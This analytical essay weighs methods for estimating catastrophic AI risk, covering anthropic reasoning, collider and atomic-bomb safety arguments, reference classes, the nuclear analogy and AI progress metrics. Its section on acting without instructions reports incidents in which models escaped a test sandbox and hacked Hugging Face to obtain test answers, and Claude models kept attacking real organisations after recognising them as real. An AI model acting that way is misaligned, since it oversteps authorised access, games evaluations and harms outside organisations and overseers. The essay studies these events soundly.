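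In 2005, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the Earth's survival for billions of years could not by itself rule out disasters that typically sterilise a region of space every thousand years. If intelligent life takes billions of years to evolve, any observers would find that their own planet had survived that long, however unlikely its survival was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. Suppose a planet has survived eleven periods with one eruption, and we want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 1 in 11. Among planets that survive, a record with a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 50%, which is the effect Ćirković and his co-authors noticed. But a planet is also about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven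 periods if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, these make the whole record about 70 times as likely at the lower chance, so the observed frequency is a good estimate after all.

The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Those who say no often compare this to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose own life never depended on eruptions here. The Martian can plainly treat the Earth's survival as evidence. A human who knows the same facts about both planets should do the same, because the only other thing the human knows is which of the two he or she is.

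Some philosophers will resist the last step, because they think that a person's own existence should affect how likely he or she thinks it is that there are many people or few. Thomas accepts that this point will remain controversial, and he admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues hard to pin down. His reply still seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic

, since the 5.5-fold gap appears only when survival is left out of the sum.

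For AI, it makes little difference who is right. A catastrophe that killed a million people would leave plenty of witnesses, so we would know if one had happened. Extinction would leave none, but even if survival counts fully as evidence, 70 years is too short a record to settle much. With a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1956, humanity would still have had a 49% chance of reaching 2026. The record is far more useful for natural dangers such as asteroids, because humans have survived those for about 200,000 years.

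### Calculating from a mechanism

The Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, began its high-energy collisions in 2010. After sixteen years without a disaster, Laplace's rule would put the chance that it destroys the Earth in its next year of operation at 1 in 18. Physicists ignore this figure because they know a great deal about what the collisions do.

Physicists had faced a similar question during the Second World War. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, feared its heat might set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere and took his calculations to Hans Bethe and others. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought even Nazi rule would be better than taking that chance. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*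 quotes him calling such a reaction "the ultimate catastrophe".

In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei can collide and fuse, which releases energy. But hot air also loses energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The fusion can spread only if it releases more energy than the air loses.

Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test. Where they were unsure of a value, they chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than anyone had reason to expect. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. At the most extreme temperatures, the losses were less than three times the gains, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could have produced those temperatures. They still called for further work, because the argument was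 complex and lacked good experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California confirmed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans.

Critics of particle colliders feared three other disasters. A collision might create a black hole, a kind of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or a bubble of altered space that expands at the speed of light. These events would be new to any laboratory, but physicists found a precedent in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces this argument to 1983.

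The cosmic-ray argument initially had a gap. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas two beams meeting head-on could create something slow enough to stay. For black holes, physicists therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast one. If collisions could make black holes that quickly swallowed the Earth, cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers can still see them. This argument was a backup to two others. The first was that theory predicts such black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that any that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth too.

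### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Physicists have never published a probability that the collider will create a dangerous black hole. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the main safety analysis, mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. A number that small is hard to rely on, because the chance that the physicists made a mistake is much larger.

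Ord and colleagues showed how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The probability of a disaster X is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the safety report's argument A is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The report gives only the risk if its argument is sound, P(X|A).

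Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, and its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues supposed that the risk of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand, since a bad argument for safety does not make disaster likely. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is then 0.999 in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Replacing the one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

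One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a flaw, though it may be too low. Researchers have estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

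Ord and colleagues also cite a flaw in the safety case for an American collider. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, the safety case was sound on this point and Tegmark and Bostrom were mistaken. Either way, able researchers published an error about whether the Earth was safe.

The least reliable number in the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed. Nobody knows how to estimate it, and one in a thousand seems high for colliders, because a flaw in one argument would not invalidate the others. If a second, independent argument had the same chance of a flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. This is why it is valuable to have three arguments that black holes pose no danger, although they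 share some physics and so are not fully independent.

### What AI risk lacks

No one has a calculation for AI like the one for burning air. The physicists knew they had to compare energy gained with energy lost, and they could put limits on both. Researchers haven't agreed on a quantity that would show whether an AI system is about to escape human control. Nitrogen also behaves the same way in every explosion, while companies replace their AI models every few months, so a good argument about one model may not apply to the next.

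AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence for collider safety. Cosmic rays have caused countless collisions at higher energies than colliders reach, without doing harm. Nobody has found systems much more capable than people that have existed for a long time, safely or otherwise.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats this as a difference of degree. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The paper is right that when doing nothing is also a choice, somebody has to work with experts' rough judgements. But the engineers based theirs on earlier flights of the same machine, where they had seen damage to its rubber seals, and they could explain why cold weather would make the damage worse.

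The same paper points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, which changes how the correction for flaws works. Suppose someone has an argument that AI is 50% likely to kill everyone, and would put the chance at 1% without that argument. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw would barely change the 50% estimate. But an argument with many uncertain steps about systems that do not yet exist is much more likely than that to be wrong. If it has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the argument has a 35% chance of being sound, and the estimate falls from 50% to about 18%.

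An equally long argument that the risk is one in a billion has the same problem, but correcting for it raises the estimate. If that argument also has a 35% chance of being sound, and the risk is 1% if it is unsound, the corrected figure is about 0.65%, more than six million times the original.

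## Which past events is AI risk fairly compared with?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count and no agreed calculation of the risk, so most people judge the danger by comparing AI with something else. Sceptics tend to choose technologies that frightened people but turned out well, while people who fear AI tend to choose the atomic bomb or the European conquest of the Americas. Each comparison assumes something about what AI is, and that assumption often affects the conclusion more than the history does.

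### The argument that earlier fears were wrong

The most common comparison is with earlier technologies that people feared. People who make it argue that those fears were wrong, so the fear of AI is wrong too. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, gave a version of this argument at a New York Times conference in December 2024, saying that everything "from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". *the doomers were right*, an essay by algon33, lists other popular examples, including fears that television would stop people reading and that machines would put textile workers out of work. It also notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI with fears of coffee.

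Some of these fears were correct. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because his critics met there, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before they stormed the Bastille. Machines did ruin the handloom weavers, though their grandchildren lived better than they had. The fears were wrong only in that most people were eventually better off, which is no reassurance about a harm that nobody would survive.

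Even if all those fears had been wrong, the argument would not prove anything about AI, just as wrongly fearing that one mushroom was poisonous doesn't show that the next one is safe.

People who compare AI risk with past false alarms may mean only that frightened people can be mistaken. That is true, but it refutes only someone who is certain of disaster, and even Irving puts the chance at no more than about 50%. People who fear AI argue the same way when they cite Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, which shows that an expert's confident denial can be wrong, but not how often such denials are wrong.

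An argument from past fears is much stronger if each fear counts towards a base rate. If nine in ten feared technologies had proved harmless, that would be a reason to start out doubtful about the next fear. But a fair count would also have to include dangers that people feared too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and nobody has made such a count. A single example like coffee, chosen because the fear was mistaken, is as weak as a list of predicted disasters that never happened. An example drawn at random from a complete list would be slightly better evidence.

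### Trains, electricity and false alarms about AI

Guo's examples also involve fears of harms much smaller than extinction. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause fits of violent madness. In 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a New York street, and the public reasonably demanded that the companies bury their cables. No credible expert appears to have thought trains or electricity would kill everyone. Some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, and a man in Hawaii sued to stop it in 2008, but physicists had examined the claim and rejected it. By contrast, some leading AI researchers do fear that AI could cause extinction.

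Earlier warnings about AI give sceptics a better argument than trains do. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist who chaired Guo's panel, said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. One such advocate then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them probably shared the advocate's worries.

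Sceptics can reply that few predictions have failed because few were specific enough to be proved wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, has repeatedly refused to give dates. Some advocates have also proposed strict rules for systems that now look harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, recommended that developers withdraw models they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Its rules would have covered models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, including one Meta had already released. The proposal did not predict disaster, but for a government deciding whether to follow such advice, a needless restriction is still a false alarm.

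This reply seems right to me, and it gives people who warn about AI a reason to say what would show they were wrong. It is weaker evidence about more capable systems, because setting a limit too low does not show that no limit is needed.

### The reference class problem

In 1866 the logician John Venn imagined John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. If living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis, the statistics alone cannot show which group Smith should go by, because he belongs to both. This is an example of the reference class problem, which arises because every case belongs to many classes and their base rates can differ.

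Narrowing the class to English people with tuberculosis leaves fewer cases to count. Each further detail shrinks it again, and a class that matched Smith in every respect would contain only Smith. A doctor who knew how the climate affects the lungs could say that his illness matters more than his nationality. Choosing a reference class for the outside view therefore takes some understanding of how the particular case works, which is the inside view.

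AI could belong to at least four classes:

| Reference class | What its record suggests | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feared consumer technologies, such as trains and television | People exaggerate the danger and then adjust | AI is a product, and its harms stay limited |
| New weapons, such as poison gas and the atomic bomb | The harm depends on who has the weapon and whether they use it | The danger comes from people who use AI against others |
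| General-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity | Work changes over decades, and some people lose their livelihoods | AI spreads only as fast as organisations can change, and people stay in charge |
| The arrival of a more capable society or species | The less capable side loses control of its future and may die out | AI pursues aims of its own and can outmatch people |

People who regard AI as a "normal technology" usually compare it with earlier general-purpose technologies, which have tended to spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Someone who judges AI by that record will expect to have time to notice and correct problems.

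Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology for its worst risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with fifty years of computing for how it spreads. He concludes that history contains no complete break, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest upheavals into new institutions. One of his examples is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. By some estimates, the population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the following century or so. Because the institutions that absorbed this upheaval were largely European, and the Aztec and Inca empires were destroyed, his conclusion is reassuring only to people who expect to be on the winning side.

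People also often use that conquest as an example of what happens when a more capable society arrives, but it fits AI less well than it first appears. Most of the victims died of diseases such as smallpox, and Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of local allies. An AI system might find human allies, but it has no obvious equivalent of smallpox.

Encounters with a more capable species have a worse record. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and within roughly two centuries had wiped out the moa, a family of giant flightless birds. The settlers hunted them for food, not out of ill will. The comparison with AI is limited because companies design, train and test their AI systems, and the moa had no such influence over the settlers. How dangerous a very capable AI would be depends largely on whether that training works, and what happened to the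 moa and the Aztecs is not evidence about that.

Choosing a class of past events for each harm is more useful than choosing one for AI as a whole. For job losses, steam and electricity are a reasonable starting point. For AI-assisted hacking, the best class is earlier cyberattacks. For the loss of human control over AI, there are loose analogies but no class with a record that would help estimate the risk.

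### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about reference classes for AI on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008. Both thought machines as capable as people would transform the world, but they disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over before anyone else caught up.

Hanson's reference class was the few occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article he published that year, presents history as a series of abrupt moves from one economic era to the next. The figures he used in the debate were:

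| Era | What grew | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Size of brains | 34 million years |
| Hunters | Human population | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | Human population | 860 years |
| Industry | The economy | 15 years, after a slower start |

The doubling time fell by factors of about 150, 270 and 57 from one era to the next. Another drop of that size now would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between 3 and 14 weeks. Hanson estimated one to two weeks. Both estimates are based on only three changes, and the table measures brains, people and output as if they were the same thing.

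Hanson also used these eras to predict who would benefit. In *Outside View of Singularity* he argued that with each breakthrough, the first people to make it had gained less of an advantage over everyone else, partly because information spread more easily. Britain, for example, began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much compared with the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". In November, according to his collected debate with Yudkowsky, he asked whether anyone should invest in an imaginary company whose tools would improve one another. Such loops have always contributed to growth without making one company the owner of everything.

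Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of reasoning even before the debate. His *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to AI, and that people tend to pick an analogy after deciding what answer they want. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) expanded on this using an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they had with earlier essays. Their past essays were an excellent guide because the students were doing the same kind of task again. Yudkowsky compared predicting from them to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many of the balls inside.

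AI does not belong to a set of closely similar past cases, so each side can pick a reference class that suits it, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one. Hanson chose farming and industry. Another blogger chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. If Yudkowsky had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the origin of human design, because anyone who had expected things to continue as before would have been badly wrong in both cases.

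Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes. Computers had improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them, so he expected faster progress if minds that ran a million times faster took over the work. His argument is a good reason to distrust the old trend, but he admitted that it gave him no dates or growth rates. One reader objected that engineers already relied on computers to design chips and needed ever more of that help to keep up the old pace.

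Hanson replied that he had never wanted to end the discussion with one projection. He saw the two views as ends of a scale, with the outside view relying on simple features that many people have tested and the inside view relying on longer chains of reasoning about hidden features. He asked Yudkowsky to show how well past predictions based on ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" had done. The request was fair, and Yudkowsky had no such record to offer.

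Hanson was less convincing about aliens. He said the obvious comparison was earlier contact between human societies, which often went badly for one side. Yudkowsky asked why he did not extrapolate the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advanced, since Hanson reasoned in much the same way when he expected AI to trade with people. Hanson had chosen a different class of past events for each case, and the historical record did not determine which class to use.

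Econlib (2013) largely sided with Hanson when the debate came out as a free book, arguing that observation is a better way to learn than imagination. That is usually true, but people still have to choose which past events to observe, such as the rise of farming, the rise of factories or the extinction of the moa.

In a 2011 rematch, described in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first to build such an AI would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. No AI team has taken over the world, but no AI has yet improved itself in the way Yudkowsky described, so his prediction remains untested.

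Hanson's predictions about timing have done badly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he compared the AI boom with earlier ones that had faded and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The boom did not fade, and *ai 45 to be determined* mentions that he lost a bet that GPT language models would bring in less than $1 billion. In 2008, he had suggested, based on his history of growth, that another great transition might be close. The two forecasts do not strictly conflict, because he expected computer copies of human brains to arrive before programmed AI. But they show how much a careful forecaster's outside view can change when he changes the reference class.

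### Too many outside views

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people should stop using the term "outside view" altogether. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, which he wrote in 2021, lists some of the methods he had heard people describe by that name:

- counting how often something happened in similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- deferring to a crowd or a survey of experts
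- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

Only the first is the original meaning, and he guessed that it made up about a fifth of the uses he heard. Most of the evidence that the outside view improves forecasts comes from this method. Someone who dismisses AI risk "on the outside view" because it sounds strange is therefore claiming support from experiments that tested something else.

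Kokotajlo also separates a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on a single case and a weaker resemblance. By that standard, Davidson's list of eleven ambitious technologies is a reference class, though a small one, while the atomic bomb and the conquest of the Americas are analogies. Kokotajlo wants people to name the method they are using so that others can judge how far to trust it. He does not object to analogies or to any other method he lists.

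He is right about the confusion, but people can keep the term if they use it only for its original meaning. It also helps to ask someone who appeals to the outside view which cases they counted.

### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI policy have worked out the analogy with nuclear weapons in more detail than any other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched for writing in English and reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works covered the early control of new technologies, international security, international agreements and safety rules within countries.

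Writers who compared AI with nuclear technology most often justified the comparison by pointing out that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to rival states and could do harm on a global scale. They also named many differences. AI is software, so it is harder to inspect, and it is advancing faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also has uses across the whole economy, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

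Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, partly because failures can be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it, so a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same response. Soviet spies also stole secrets from the American bomb project, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, concludes that an AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for last-minute safety work.

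The most discussed proposal was a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most authors doubted that anyone could copy it directly, because inspectors can measure uranium but cannot easily track software that changes every few months. But one argued that inspections could work if they focused on the computer chips that AI needs.

The review also notes that lessons from nuclear history are limited because that history happened only once, so nobody can see what would have followed from a different decision, and because the surviving records may be biased. The review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case. Its sample therefore probably included many works by people who found the comparison useful. This makes the review good evidence of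 how researchers use the analogy, but poor evidence of whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, based their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) on a course they taught American officials about how to use history. They recommended writing down the likenesses and differences between two events before drawing a lesson from the comparison. One of their cases was the 1976 swine flu campaign, when experts were thinking of the 1918 pandemic. The two viruses were alike, but in 1918 doctors had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed the flu, and the war had crowded soldiers together in camps and ships.

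For a claim about danger, it also helps to ask which differences would change how the harm happens. Unlike changes in fashion, antibiotics would change how a pandemic like the 1918 flu does harm, because they treat one of its main causes of death.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons requires knowing what has limited nuclear harm. Enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to make, so few states have the bomb. Those states' leaders have expected retaliation if they used it. A bomb may go off by accident, but it can't act on its own to copy itself or resist being dismantled.

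| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | Would this change how the harm happens? |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has the files can copy a model | Yes, because many more people could cause the harm |
| An AI system can take actions that nobody chose | Yes, because harm would not require a human decision |
| Private companies lead the work | Not directly, but it changes who could prevent the harm |
| No disaster has produced agreement about the danger | No, but it makes political action harder |
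| AI has uses across the economy | Partly, because it could do harm in more places, and it also makes restrictions more costly |

Some of the likenesses matter little as well. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, but so did penicillin.

For deliberate misuse of AI, the nuclear comparison is fair up to a point. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments could try to control chips as they control uranium. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. The larger difference is that once a model has been released or stolen, others can copy it, which they can't do with a stolen warhead, and controlling chips then does much less good.

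AI's similarities to nuclear weapons matter more when the risk is conflict between states. Some strategists have proposed an AI version of nuclear deterrence, in which each power would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage its systems. But a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while a rival's progress in AI may be hidden inside a data centre. A government might misjudge how close a rival was to dominance, and so attack too early or wait too long.

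The comparison with nuclear weapons fails for the loss of human control, because that danger comes from the AI system's own actions. Hatz et al. do not include this among the main differences they list, which mostly concern how to govern AI. A nuclear war may be a fair measure of how bad a loss of control could be, but eighty years of nuclear history provide no evidence about how likely a loss of control is.

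## What is said to set AI apart, and how well is each point supported?

People who call AI unprecedented usually point to four differences from earlier technologies: AI systems act on their own, work in almost every field, improve very fast and help build their successors, and might cause mistakes that are impossible to reverse. Each difference has a closer precedent than the atomic bomb, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

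For each difference, it helps to ask separately whether AI can do something new and whether it causes a new kind or amount of harm. In 1960 the first successful weather satellite let people photograph storms from space, a new ability that harmed nobody. Thalidomide was one of many sedatives when doctors began prescribing it in the late 1950s, but it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about what AI can do, though people often cite it as evidence of harm.

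### Acting without instructions

An AI agent is a model that can take actions on a computer. Its user sets a goal, and the agent chooses the steps. People who find this alarming say that earlier machines did only what their operators made them do.

That was not quite true of computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm meant to spread quietly. He misjudged how often it would copy itself onto computers it had already reached. It slowed thousands of them almost to a halt, and he could not call it back. But a worm only repeats steps that its author wrote. Within days, programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the code, worked out exactly what it could do, and published fixes that stopped it.

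In July 2026 two companies disclosed that their models had gone further. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. Without being told to, the models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

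Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. These models had not needed to break out. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

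- Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Its attack reached 15 real computers, including one at a security company it had not been aiming at.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

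These incidents are good evidence of a new capability. No worm could have worked out where someone might keep the answers to a test. A worm also fails against a machine once its owner has fixed the flaws the worm uses, whereas a model can look for another way in, so one of the main limits on worms does not apply to models. The harm was familiar, however. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, the model obtained passwords and reached a few hundred rows of a company's data, as human hackers have done for decades.

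The strongest doubt is about what "on their own" means. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked their models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, calls talk of autonomous entities escaping human oversight a "broken metaphor" that misdirects public concern. Some news reports support this complaint. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, used the word "rogue", which suggests rebellion, while OpenAI described models going to extreme lengths to pass a test.

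Sinha is right that the incidents are no evidence of hostile aims. A model that would do anything for a high score and a model that wanted to escape might both have raided Hugging Face, so the raid gives little reason to favour either explanation. But a model doesn't need hostile aims to do damage that nobody ordered. Anthropic's explanation, that its models mistook real targets for simulated ones, fits its own incidents better than it fits OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models got past the barrier meant to contain them. Even at Anthropic, it doesn't fully explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real.

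Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, where models have more safeguards and few people ask them to break into anything.

### Working in almost every field

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, only better. If it will, theahura argues, there will be no jobs left for people. Theahura has heard no good reason why any particular task should be beyond AI, and suggests that companies could automate the remaining tasks by paying enough people to be recorded at work, then training the next model on the recordings.

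Electricity also reached almost every field. It lit streets, ran factories and drove trams, and it put lamplighters and ice cutters out of work. Those people could look for jobs that electricity could not do, because it only supplied power and people still had to do the thinking. Theahura claims that AI would remove this option.

AI is already unusually general, since a single model can draft a contract, explain a blood test and write a computer program. But its progress has been uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it much easier to train a model by rewarding success. Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

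METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave them some of this harder work in the autumn of 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Recording people at work may not help much with tasks like these, because even experts struggle to say what a good result looks like.

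Theahura is right that sceptics who said AI could never do something have often been wrong. But we can't infer from the lack of a known barrier when, or whether, AI will master the remaining tasks. Even if it does, human jobs would not necessarily disappear, because somebody would still have to decide what AI should do and check that it was done.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI has a new, though incomplete, capability, but it does not yet show a new harm. Mass unemployment would be a new harm only if it became permanent, and AI has not caused mass unemployment in any country. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) reports that a historian of technology told a conference in November that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

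Generality could also do harm in a less dramatic way. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once, as engineers feared the millennium bug would. Electricity has this weakness too. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

### Improving fast

Computing power is the obvious precedent for fast improvement. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for several decades, and engineers used each generation of computers to design the next.

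The best measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's assessment of 20 November, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with about 40% a year for the number of transistors on a chip. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

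This is faster than the earlier trend but not a large discontinuity. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Going from one hour to 27 takes nearly five doublings. At the old rate that would have taken about 33 months, but it took 20. Models are therefore about 13 months ahead of the earlier trend, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required for a jump. The comparison is rough because METR's newest tasks are harder than its old ones.

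METR's figures also have weaknesses. In its January test set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people treat a measure of software tasks as a forecast for office workers in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the deeper objection that no measure of AI ability has even units like a thermometer's. Going from one hour to two may be a smaller or larger improvement than going from 16 to 32, so a steady doubling of time horizons does not prove that ability is growing exponentially. But the same objection applies to claims that progress has stalled, and a model that can do three days' skilled work is plainly more useful than one that can do an hour's.

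### Building the next model

METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, Anthropic's researchers would have worked about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

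The estimate depends on the method. METR's main estimate was 1.9, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Other ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further speed-up over the next year.

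Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide such details whether or not they were alarming, so the redactions aren't evidence either way. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement. In its favour, METR took no payment from Anthropic and has criticised the company before. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model posed very little risk of this kind, but found the company's evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

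Anthropic's account changed during the autumn. In August it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

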